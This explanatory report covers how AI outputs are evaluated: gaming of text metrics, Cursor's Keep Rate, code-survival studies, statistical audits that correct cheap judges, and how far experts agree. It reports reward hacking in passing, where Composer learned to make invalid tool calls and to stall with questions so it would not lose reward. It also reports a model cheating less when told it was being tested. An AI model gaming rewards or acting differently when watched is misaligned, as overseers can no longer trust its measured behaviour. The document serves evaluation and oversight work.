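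It is not a fair description of the results on the other two datasets. On the larger set of student reviews, the metric's correlation was less than half that of any judge and also lower than those of GEM, TVD-MI and GPPM. On news summaries, its correlation was about half that of the judges. BERTScore, an older metric that compares numerical representations of words, did better on news summaries, with a correlation of 0.25, but its correlations on both sets of student reviews were negative.

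The comparison with Haiku holds the model constant, and the judge did better on all four datasets. The new metric's figures may also be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose it from twelve designs partly for its correlations on these same datasets. This is the regressional mechanism again, since selecting the best performer also selects for favourable errors.

TVD-MI's correlations were only 0.04 to 0.29, even though Robertson and Koyejo had earlier found that it separated good-faith agents from problematic ones very clearly. Telling a distorted summary from a faithful one is evidently much easier than ranking honest outputs in the order people would.

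### When insensitivity passes for resistance

A metric that gave every text the same score would pass all 30 manipulation tests and fail all 37 degradation tests, so the number of manipulation failures means little by itself.

TVD-MI shows the problem in a milder form. It failed no manipulation tests, but it missed 15 of the 37 degradations. Its score was far from constant, since swapping an ICLR review for one of another paper lowered it by about nine standard deviations. But reversing the opinions in a review, which still left the critic able to identify the paper, changed the score by only −0.05, with a margin of error of 0.14.

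In three of the 15 failures, the damage significantly raised TVD-MI's score. The largest rise, 0.34 standard deviations, came from making medical answers extremely short. This edit could not have increased the true mutual information unless the model that shortened the answers added information of its own. The critic had probably missed information in the longer answers that was easier to detect in the short ones. The error bound allows this kind of gain.

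A noisy metric can also pass because the test can't detect a small rise. Adding meaningless sentences to the larger set of student reviews raised GEM's score by 0.06 standard deviations and the scores of both TVD-MI and the statement-level metric by 0.05. Only GEM failed, because its rise exceeded its margin of error, which was 0.05, compared with 0.14 for TVD-MI and 0.06 for the statement-level metric. Xu, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that random variation can obscure their robustness results, and suggest repeating the model's judgements and using more unrelated references.

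Comparing a metric's responses to harmful and harmless edits shows whether it is insensitive to damage. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of stress tests for AI judges, includes edits that should reverse a verdict and others that should leave it unchanged. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) is stricter, crediting a metric with detecting damage only if the damage changes the score more than the heaviest harmless paraphrase of the same text does. TVD-MI would fail that condition on reversed opinions, regardless of how well it resists manipulation.

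The statement-level metric does much better. It failed three degradation tests, all involving surface reports, one on news summaries and one on each of the two sets of answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best judge on these tests, failed four, also all involving surface reports. For answers to questions, though, a surface report is just what Haiku writes when given the question, and it may be a good answer. Sonnet scored these reports 1.18 standard deviations above the original medical answers. Xu, Lu and colleagues treat this as rewarding superficial text, but only a medical expert could say which answers were better.

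### Tricks chosen in advance

The researchers fixed their edits before testing, and no adversary adapted to the metrics. This matters because a metric that resists one version of an edit can fail against another, as GEM did. In 2024, Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues found that neither rephrasing nor meaningless sentences significantly raised GEM's scores on ICLR reviews. In the 2026 trial, GEM failed five of the six manipulation tests on ICLR reviews, including rephrasing. The researchers think their rephrasing was stronger because it allowed the model to reorganise the review. It raised GEM's scores by only 0.07 standard deviations, less than it raised the judges' scores, but the instruction was only slightly freer.

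An adversary that could try thousands of edits would probably look for a larger exploit, and the statement-level metric's formula suggests one. The score depends on how many of the reference's statements the output supports, with no deduction for anything else the output says. If the flood summary added that the mayor had caused the disaster, and no reference mentioned the mayor, its score would stay at 0.65. A reviewer could likewise list twenty objections to a paper in the hope that another reviewer had raised three of them. The unrelated references would discount stock complaints such as "more experiments are needed", but not objections that name the paper's own datasets and methods. The recall reward that Jarmak withdrew had the same weakness. None of the trial's edits added false or useless claims to an otherwise intact text.

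The references can also bias the scores. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues warn that if the same language model wrote every reference, GEM might unfairly give that model the highest score. A developer who generates references to save money could therefore be measuring how closely outputs resemble that model's writing.

Xu, Lu and colleagues propose two next steps: an adversary that searches for edits that raise the score, and training with the metric as a reward. They cite the self-training experiment by Feng, Zhang and colleagues as a precedent, but that experiment did not use the score as a reward. The statement-level metric has not yet been tested against a model trained to raise its score.

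## How much agent-written code users keep

The text metrics score an output as soon as an agent has written it. Cursor, the coding-tool company, also measures Keep Rate, the share of an agent's proposed code changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals (Heule and Katz, *Continually improving our agent harness*). If users rewrite the code or ask the agent to fix it, less of the original remains, and Cursor takes this as a sign that the first answer was poor.

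Cursor compares Keep Rates in A/B tests of its harness, the software that gives a model its instructions, context and tools. It also has a language model read each user's reply to the agent's first output and judge whether the user was satisfied. A user who moves on to the next feature probably got what they wanted, while one who pastes in a crash report did not. In one test, Cursor tried a more expensive model for summarising the agent's context, but dropped the idea because it made a negligible difference to quality. Heule and Katz do not say which measure Cursor based that decision on.

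This is a vendor describing its own metric. Heule and Katz publish no Keep Rates, and they do not say how long the intervals are or whether a line still counts as kept after being reformatted or moved to another file. Jain, in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, says the company looks for consistent movement across several such measures rather than optimising any single one. Jain also cites the internal benchmark's agreement with these measures as evidence that the benchmark is sound. That makes them the gold measure for the benchmark, but neither post reports checking them against expert review.

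### How the interval changes the ranking

Suppose two agents each propose 1,000 lines of code, and the developer checks how many remain after one day and after 60 days.

| Agent | Lines kept after 1 day | Lines kept after 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| A | 950 | 700 |
| B | 900 | 800 |

A leads by five percentage points after a day, so a company that checked only then would choose A. After 60 days B leads by ten points, because users later changed 26% of A's lines that survived the first day and 11% of B's. A's code might run immediately but be hard to extend, while B's might need some renaming on the first day and little change after that.

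Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, found a similar pattern in 644,177 lines that people and agents had added to 215 open-source projects. After 30 days, 90.4% of the human lines were unchanged, compared with 88.2% of Devin's and 88.8% of lines from more closely supervised agents, such as GitHub's Copilot. The order reversed after about 45 to 60 days. By the end of the study, developers had changed 25.0% of the human lines, 21.5% of Devin's and 20.1% of the supervised agents'. Neither agent group differed significantly from the human one over the whole period, so the data don't establish whose code lasts longer.

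The uncertainty is large because lines in the same project tend to change together. Allowing for this raised the standard error of the Devin comparison from 0.008 to 0.38, as if the sample were about 2,000 times smaller. An A/B test that treats every line as a separate observation would understate the uncertainty for the same reason.

### Why users' edits are hard to game

Users have a strong reason to throw out bad code because it harms them, whereas an AI judge can approve it without consequence. The key-value store that saved nothing passed its tests, but anyone who used it would have lost data. In Rahman and colleagues' data, people made 87.7% of the later commits (saved sets of changes) that altered agent-written lines, so people do most of the upkeep.

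The delay also makes retention harder to game, because the agent has finished by the time users decide what to keep, so it can't inspect the check or keep resubmitting until it passes. Training could still reinforce whatever behaviour led to high retention, as it can with hidden tests, but the wait makes such training slow. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a process that can produce a new version of Cursor's Composer model every five hours. At that pace, a 30-day Keep Rate would arrive 144 versions later. Since they want training data to come from the current version or one very close to it, long-term retention would suit them better as a check than as a reward.

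### Code that stays or goes for other reasons

If a user accepts a large change without reading it, all of the code stays in place until something breaks. Abandoned projects are a more extreme case. A user who gives up on an app after a weekend never removes any of its code, so the agent gets a Keep Rate of 100%.

Even in active projects, survival depends heavily on where the code is. In *Will It Survive?* (2026), Rahman, Begoug and Shihab tried to predict which files would change again after an agent changed them. A model that used the words in the code had an AUC of 0.70, while a simpler one that used only the file's size and its number of recent changes reached 0.78. The researchers caution that stable code may just be in a part of the system that people rarely change.

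Random assignment in an A/B test deals with some of this, because both versions of the agent should get a similar mix of abandoned projects and quiet files. These make the difference between the versions look smaller, but they don't favour either one. For example, if 40% of users abandon their projects immediately, a true difference of ten points among the rest becomes six points across all users.

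Random assignment doesn't help when the new version changes how much code the agent writes or how closely users read it. Small, safe edits tend to last, so an agent can raise its Keep Rate by attempting less. Suppose users keep 800 of the 1,000 lines an agent proposes. A new version proposes only 200 lines, and users keep 190. Keep Rate rises from 80% to 95%, but users end up with 610 fewer lines they wanted. Counting kept lines instead would reward long-winded code.

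Users also delete good code. A developer may ask for three designs of a page, compare them and delete two, which limits the Keep Rate to about a third even if all three were excellent. Later changes are also often unrelated to faults. Rahman and colleagues used language models to classify 5,303 commits that changed the lines in their follow-up study, then corrected the results using 618 commits labelled by a person. Only about a quarter of the commits fixed a defect, and the share was almost the same for human and agent code. Among edits to the content of lines, 18.8% changed only the spacing.

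Xia and Miller (2026) found in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* that agents' commits accounted for nearly half of the later changes and deletions of agent-written lines. An agent asked to correct its earlier work could therefore avoid lowering its Keep Rate by adding code around the mistake instead of replacing it, leaving the user with a longer and more tangled program.

### Similar retention, different defects

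Xia and Miller also provide the most direct evidence here on whether retention reflects defects. They tracked code in 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Within the same project, agent-written lines were changed or deleted at 1.11 times the rate of human-written ones, which was not a clear difference (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45). For corrective changes, such as bug fixes and security repairs, the ratio was 1.49 (interval 1.05 to 2.12).

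After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. That gap is easy to miss in an overall survival rate, because developers changed far more lines for other reasons. In the raw counts, 75.8% of agent lines survived, compared with 65.6% of human lines, but the agent lines were generally newer, so developers had had less time to change them.

Agents' commits also introduced 1.51 times as many serious security warnings per line of source code as human commits did. The warnings came from an automatic scanner, which can raise false alarms, but counting them does not require anyone to interpret a later commit.

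The result on corrective changes does depend on that interpretation. Rahman and colleagues applied a similar method to their own data and got a ratio of 0.68 when they identified fixes mainly by keywords and 1.37 when they used language models. Neither figure was statistically significant. Keywords can mislead because developers use "fix" loosely. One commit that restyled 128 of Devin's lines counted as a repair because its title began with "fix:".

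Code merged without review may still be changed later. In Xia and Miller's project-level results, where the share of changes merged without review was ten percentage points higher, the rate of change for agent lines relative to human lines was about 6% higher. However, the study included only projects with regular activity, and the six project characteristics it considered explained 6% of the variation between projects.

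None of these studies had experts rate individual changes and then checked whether the better ones lasted longer. They also followed only code that maintainers had already merged. Keep Rate is measured from when the agent proposes the code, so it also covers work that users reject immediately. It may be more informative at that stage, but the survival studies provide no evidence for this.

### How to count a surviving line

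The survival studies also show how much retention figures depend on method. *Will It Survive?* found that developers changed lines from supervised agents at 0.76 times the rate of human-written lines when it weighted every merged change equally. When it weighted every line equally, the difference was no longer significant because a few very large changes dominated the result.

In their follow-up, Rahman and colleagues analysed the data in 44 ways for each group of agents. Supervised agents' code lasted longer than human code in 24 analyses and less time in one, with no significant difference in the other 19. Devin's code lasted longer than human code in one analysis and less time in three, with no significant difference in the other 40. A single change contained 41.7% of Devin's lines. The Devin comparison within projects also could not detect a difference in the rate of change smaller than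 roughly threefold, so the 40 analyses that found no significant difference do not show that Devin's code lasts as long as human code.

Even recognising a surviving line is difficult. Inserting a line at the top of a file moves every line below it down by one, and a program that tracks line numbers may report that they have all changed. In a manual check, only 35.9% of the changes such a program reported were real. A program that followed each line through moves and renamed files was right 98.7% of the time. Two companies using different programs could therefore publish very different Keep Rates for the same code.

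### What Cursor did to whole projects

Code that users keep can still cause trouble. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compares 807 open-source projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that did not. It uses difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison projects from the change in the adopting ones to remove trends that affect both groups equally.

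The researchers worked with logarithms, so the subtraction amounts to dividing one growth factor by the other. For example, if code-checker warnings grew by 50% in the projects that adopted Cursor and by 15% in the others, the estimated effect of Cursor would be 1.50 ÷ 1.15, a rise of about 30%.

Projects that adopted Cursor added 281% more lines than expected in the first month and 48% more in the second, with no significant gain after that. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30% and a measure of code complexity by 41%, and both increases persisted. The checker examined each project's current code every month, so all the warnings concerned code the project still had. Under Keep Rate, any of that code written by Cursor would count as a success.

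The extra warnings may partly reflect the larger amount of code. In a second analysis, which accounted for how growth and code quality affect each other, adopting Cursor had no significant effect of its own on warnings, though it still raised complexity. The same analysis found that higher complexity and more warnings led to fewer added lines the following month. The study did not measure retention, but this slowdown could inflate it, because developers who avoid working on tangled code also leave more of it in place.

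The study identified adopters by a Cursor configuration file, which shows that somebody had tried the tool but not how much of the code it wrote. The teams that adopted Cursor may also have been about to take on more complicated work, and matching projects on past activity can't fully rule that out. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025, so the effects may differ in size for current ones.

### Training on what users do

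Cursor has trained models on user behaviour, although its posts do not establish that it has used Keep Rate as a reward. Its autocomplete feature, Tab, learns from whether users accept or reject a suggestion, which they do immediately. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing a suggestion has an expected reward of

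0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should show it only when p is above 25%.

The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. Part of the aim was to reduce distractions, so this is an improvement for Tab. But it also shows that the acceptance rate can rise sharply while users accept almost the same amount of work.

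Composer, which makes larger edits, also trains on users' responses. In an A/B test, the share of its edits that persisted in the codebase rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues do not say how long an edit had to last or whether persistence was part of the reward. If persistence was rewarded, training should increase it whether or not the code gets better. The fall in dissatisfied messages is evidence that the code did get better, unless the reward included those messages too.

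The same researchers argue that gaming is harder when real users provide the feedback, and that each attempt effectively becomes a bug report. But their own examples show that it still happens. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as the one that reads files. Composer therefore learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail.

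Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Some of those questions were presumably useful, but the reward never pushed the model back towards editing, and its editing rate began to fall. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Keep Rate alone could have failed to show the problem, or even risen, because it counts only the code an agent writes.

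## Auditing a random sample to correct a cheap score

A developer can find out how far a cheap score departs from quality by asking experts to review a random sample of outputs and comparing their verdicts with the cheap scores. The developer can then use the average difference to correct the score for all the outputs, including those no expert has read.

### How the correction works

Suppose an AI judge grades 10,000 outputs and passes 82% of them. Experts review 200 of the outputs, picked at random, and find that the judge wrongly passed 38 of them (19%) and wrongly failed 4 (2%). The corrected pass rate is

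82% − 19% + 2% = 65%.

In general,

corrected average = average cheap score of all outputs + average of (expert score − cheap score) in the sample.

The margin of error comes almost entirely from the sample. Each audited output counts as −1 if the judge wrongly passed it, +1 if the judge wrongly failed it, and 0 otherwise. These values average −0.17 and have a variance of 0.19 + 0.02 − 0.17², or 0.181. With 200 reviews, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about ±6 points.

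This is a simple case of prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines a few trusted measurements with many cheap predictions. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proved that the method's confidence intervals are valid whatever model makes the predictions. Even if the judge were badly biased or scored at random, the corrected mean would still be right on average. But the sample must represent all the outputs. If the experts reviewed only work that users had complained about, the correction would be too large.

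### How many expert reviews it saves

The 200 expert reviews alone would have given a margin of error of 6.6 points. Matching the corrected estimate's margin would have taken about 247 expert reviews, so using the judge saved only about a fifth of the reviewing.

A more accurate judge saves many more expert reviews. Suppose the true pass rate is still 65%, but the judge passes 68%, with 5% of outputs wrongly passed and 2% wrongly failed. The same 200 expert reviews then give a margin of error of about 3.8 points. Without the judge, reaching that margin would take about 620 expert reviews, so the judge saves about two thirds of them.

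Extra reviews are necessary because the judge's error varies from one output to the next. If a judge scored every output exactly 17 points too high, a single review would reveal the correction, and the bias wouldn't reduce the saving.

The simple correction can also rely too heavily on a poor judge. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adds a weight, λ. For an average, the estimate becomes

expert average in the sample + λ × (judge's average overall − judge's average in the sample).

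Suppose the sample happened to be easier than the rest, so that experts passed 69% of it and the judge passed 86%, compared with the judge's 82% overall. With λ = 1, the estimate is 65%, as in the simple correction. With λ = 0, the judge's scores have no effect and the estimate is 69%. The best weight for the first judge is about 0.65, which gives 66.4%.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applied the method to comparisons between translation systems and tested it on six datasets. With the best weight and many more unreviewed outputs than reviewed ones, the share of expert reviews saved is about the square of the correlation between the cheap scores and the experts' scores. When comparing two systems, the correlation is between the differences in their scores on the same inputs. For the judges in the example, the correlations are 0.53 and 0.85, so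 the best weight saves 28% and 71% of the reviews.

This rule can be applied to the trial of text metrics by Xu, Lu and colleagues. GPT-5-mini's highest correlation with human ratings was 0.63, which implies a saving of about 40% of expert time. The statement-level metric, which resisted every embellishment in the trial, had correlations of 0.20 to 0.47, which imply savings of 4% to 22%. These figures are rough because the trial used rank correlations and the rule uses ordinary ones. Still, the metric that was harder to game would have saved less expert time on ordinary outputs.

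### A trial with five sources of answers

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested a more elaborate correction on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. The answers came from Llama 3.3 70B, a second run of that model, a version of it with different instructions, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a setup that gave deliberately poor, confusing answers. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, scored all the answers.

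The gold measure was GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much per score as the cheaper judge. No human experts took part. Both judges came from OpenAI, and the correction would not have removed any preference they shared.

The method fits a curve that converts the cheap score into the expected gold score, rather than subtracting a constant. A cheap score of 0.9 might correspond to a gold score of 0.7, and 0.5 to 0.45. The best version also accounted for answer length, because judges often prefer longer answers.

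With gold scores for 5% of the first model's answers, or about 250, the method ranked 99% of pairs of setups correctly. It cost $4.05, compared with $55 for having GPT-5 score everything. Across all the sample sizes and shares of gold labels tested, its accuracy averaged 94%, compared with 90.9% for the uncorrected judge. Correcting the judge's scores without considering length raised accuracy only to 91.8%, so most of the improvement came from adjusting for length.

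The correction improved the scores themselves much more, cutting their typical error by 72%. The 95% confidence intervals around the uncorrected scores missed the true value in all 50 repetitions, while the best corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

The $4.05 excludes the cost of checking whether a curve learned from one model also works for the others. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 gold labels per model for this. At GPT-5's price, 200 labels for each of the other four setups would add $1.76, reducing the saving from about 14-fold to about 9-fold.

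These checks are worth doing because the curve worked for three of the four other setups but overrated the deliberately unhelpful one by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. In such cases, Landesberg and Narayan advise learning a new curve or declining to report an absolute score. They also warn that a model can pass the check while the curve overrates some kinds of answers and underrates others, because the check tests only the average.

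The unhelpful setup was a fixed test, like the tricks used in the trials of text metrics. Nobody trained a model to score well with the cheap judge and then measured how quickly the correction became inaccurate.

### When the correction expires

The judge described earlier passed 82% of outputs when only 65% should have passed. If the developer trains the agent on this judge's verdicts, the agent may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

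| | Judge's pass rate | True gap | True pass rate | Rate with the old correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82% | 17 points | 65% | 65% |
| After training | 90% | 30 points | 60% | 73% |

With the old correction, quality appears to have risen by eight points when it has fallen by five. Scoring another 10,000 outputs with the judge would only make this wrong estimate look more precise. The statistical guarantee still holds for the outputs from which the experts' sample came, but training has replaced them with outputs of a different kind, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

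A developer can work out when to audit again from the decision that depends on the score. Let C be the latest corrected score, m its margin of error, T the lowest score at which the decision would stay the same, and d the number of points by which the gap grows per training step. After s steps, the old correction is too generous by d × s points. The decision is safe only while this is less than C − T − m, so the next audit is due before

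s = (C − T − m) ÷ d.

Suppose the two rows of the table are 1,000 steps apart, and an audit of 200 outputs at the second finds that 60% are acceptable, with a margin of about 6.7 points. The gap has grown by 13 points per 1,000 steps. If the company will release the agent only when at least 50% of its work is acceptable, the low end of the audit's range, 53.3%, leaves 3.3 points to spare, so the company should audit again within about 250 steps. The growth rate is uncertain by about 9 points, so a cautious company would assume 22 points per 1,000 steps and audit after 150.

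Estimating d takes two audits, so the first interval should be short. The formula also assumes that the gap will keep growing at the same rate. This is unsafe after a change to the judge, the agent's instructions, the mix of tasks or the training method, so any of these changes should prompt an immediate audit. A rise in the judge's score is a useful warning but a poor measure of how much the gap has grown. In the example, the score rose by 8 points while the gap grew by 13.

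Small audits can miss even a large change. Suppose the gap grows until 31% of outputs are wrongly passed and 1% are wrongly failed. A second audit of 200 outputs would have about an 80% chance of detecting that growth, while an audit of 50, the low end of Landesberg and Narayan's range, would have about a 40% chance.

The regressional mechanism affects audited scores too. If 20 versions of an agent are equally good and each corrected score has a standard error of 3 points, the highest score will overstate quality by almost 6 points on average. The developer should therefore audit the top-scoring version again with a new sample.

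### Secrecy, chance and hindsight

Manheim discusses several ways to make a metric harder to game, and a random audit can use most of them. One is secrecy, since people can't optimize for a metric they don't know. But secrecy fades as rewards reveal what the evaluator wants. Reinforcement learning can speed this up, as in the rubric experiments, where models exploited rubrics they had never seen. An audit stays secret longer if its results aren't used in the training reward.

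The agent also shouldn't be able to recognise an audit. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment with a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when it was told in an extra line that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed (57% without the line and 53% with it). The experiment used only one artificial task, but it suggests that experts who audit announced tests could see a much more honest agent than users get. Choosing the sample after the work is finished avoids this problem, because nothing distinguishes an audited task while the agent is working on it.

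Random audits also discourage gaming, but only slightly if they are rare. In the example, experts review 2% of outputs. A trick that adds 0.1 points to the judge's score still raises the average reward unless the penalty for getting caught is at least 5 points. An audit of this size is therefore better at measuring gaming than at deterring it. Adding a penalty that large to the reward would also give the agent an incentive to learn to fool the experts.

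A purely random sample is also inefficient for rare faults. In Jarmak's example, 20 of 1,000 outputs have defects, so a random sample of 100 would contain about two. If the judge missed one of them, its measured detection rate would halve. Reviewing more of the suspicious outputs helps, provided the developer weights the results to match the whole set.

Suppose a cheap detector flags 50 of the 1,000 outputs. Experts review all 50 and find 15 defects, then review a random 100 of the other 950 and find one. Scaling that one defect up to all 950 gives an estimated 9.5, so the estimated total is 24.5 defects, or about 2.5% of outputs. Dividing the 16 defects found by the 150 reviews would give 11%, which is far too high.

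Manheim also considers choosing the criteria after the work is done, which lets the evaluator penalise tricks that nobody foresaw. But evaluators may then pick criteria that justify a decision they have already made. To limit this, Manheim suggests leaving only part of the metric open, such as the weights, and giving the choice to someone who isn't directly involved. In a repeated audit, new criteria can also make the gap grow just because the experts have become stricter. Developers can avoid this by keeping the criteria fixed for the verdict used in the correction and recording new kinds of fault separately.

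### Why averaging several proxies may not help

Manheim's other main strategy is diversification, or using several metrics instead of one. One objection is that the average of several proxies is itself a proxy, which an agent can optimise like any other.

The objection is strongest when the proxies make similar mistakes. Suppose a developer averages k AI judges whose errors are equally large and have a correlation of ρ with one another. The variance of the average error, as a share of one judge's, is

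ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ k.

If the correlation between judges' errors (ρ) is 0.6, averaging five judges still leaves 68% of the error variance of a single judge, and no number of judges can bring it below 60%. Training can exploit the mistakes the judges share, but it can also exploit a single judge's mistakes, since a trick that raises one judge's score by 10 points adds 2 points to the average of five. Manheim makes the same point about schools, where testing more subjects does not stop pupils from cheating.

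Combining metrics that fail in different ways offers more protection against gaming. Padding a report might raise an AI judge's score but lower a conciseness score, so padding helps only if the gain outweighs the loss. But Manheim warns that a complicated combination can also make it harder for its designers to see how someone could game it.

Keeping the metrics separate avoids some of this. Suppose the judge's score rises from 80 to 90 while the share of code that users keep falls from 80% to 70%. The average stays at 80 and hides the conflict, but a developer who sees both numbers has a good reason to order an audit. Manheim also suggests treating a metric as a minimum standard instead of something to maximise. An agent then gains nothing by pushing its score beyond the threshold, though it also has no reason to do better work after reaching it.

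### How far experts agree

An audit is only as reliable as its experts' judgments, and on some tasks experts hardly agree. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), ten AI safety researchers judged 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner.

Before the discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Afterwards they agreed 49% of the time, so the discussion did not improve agreement overall. Agreement was 68% for judgements made after the discussion with strong confidence, but those were fewer than a fifth of the comparisons.

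Baig and colleagues then built a benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with these verdicts an estimated 77% of the time, or 83% on the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the verdicts 60% of the time. Under the squared-correlation rule, a judge that accurate would reduce the number of expert reviews needed by only about 4%.

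Some of the disagreement was avoidable, since 28% of it came from misreadings, confusing text or uncertainty about the question. Another 44% came from different expectations about what would work, or different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count, which more careful reading wouldn't settle. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and the paper's timetable supports this estimate. With more time they might have agreed more often, but each review would have cost more.

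Disagreement makes an audit less sensitive. Suppose each expert independently gives the right verdict with probability a. Two experts then agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

Agreement of 77% between two experts implies that each is right about 87% of the time, and agreement of 53% implies only 62%. If experts pass bad work as often as they fail good work, an audit multiplies any true difference in pass rates by 2a − 1, where a is the fraction of reviews each expert gets right. A real difference of 10 points between two agents would look like about 7 points with the first group of experts and 2.4 with the second. Detecting it would take roughly 17 times as many reviews from the second group as from perfect experts.

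The correction requires a random sample of all the work, so an auditor can't keep only the clear cases, as *TASTE* does. The auditor can have two experts independently review some of the outputs, then report how often the two agree.

When results can be observed, they can replace expert opinion, as they did for the rubrics induced from known outcomes. *TasteVal* (2026) tests research judgement this way, by scoring predictions against experimental results. Its best model beat the expert baseline, but no model matched the experts on *TASTE*. The two benchmarks set different tasks, so this difference doesn't show which gold measure is better. But on *TASTE* a model loses marks whenever it disagrees with the chosen expert, even if an experiment would have proved the model right.
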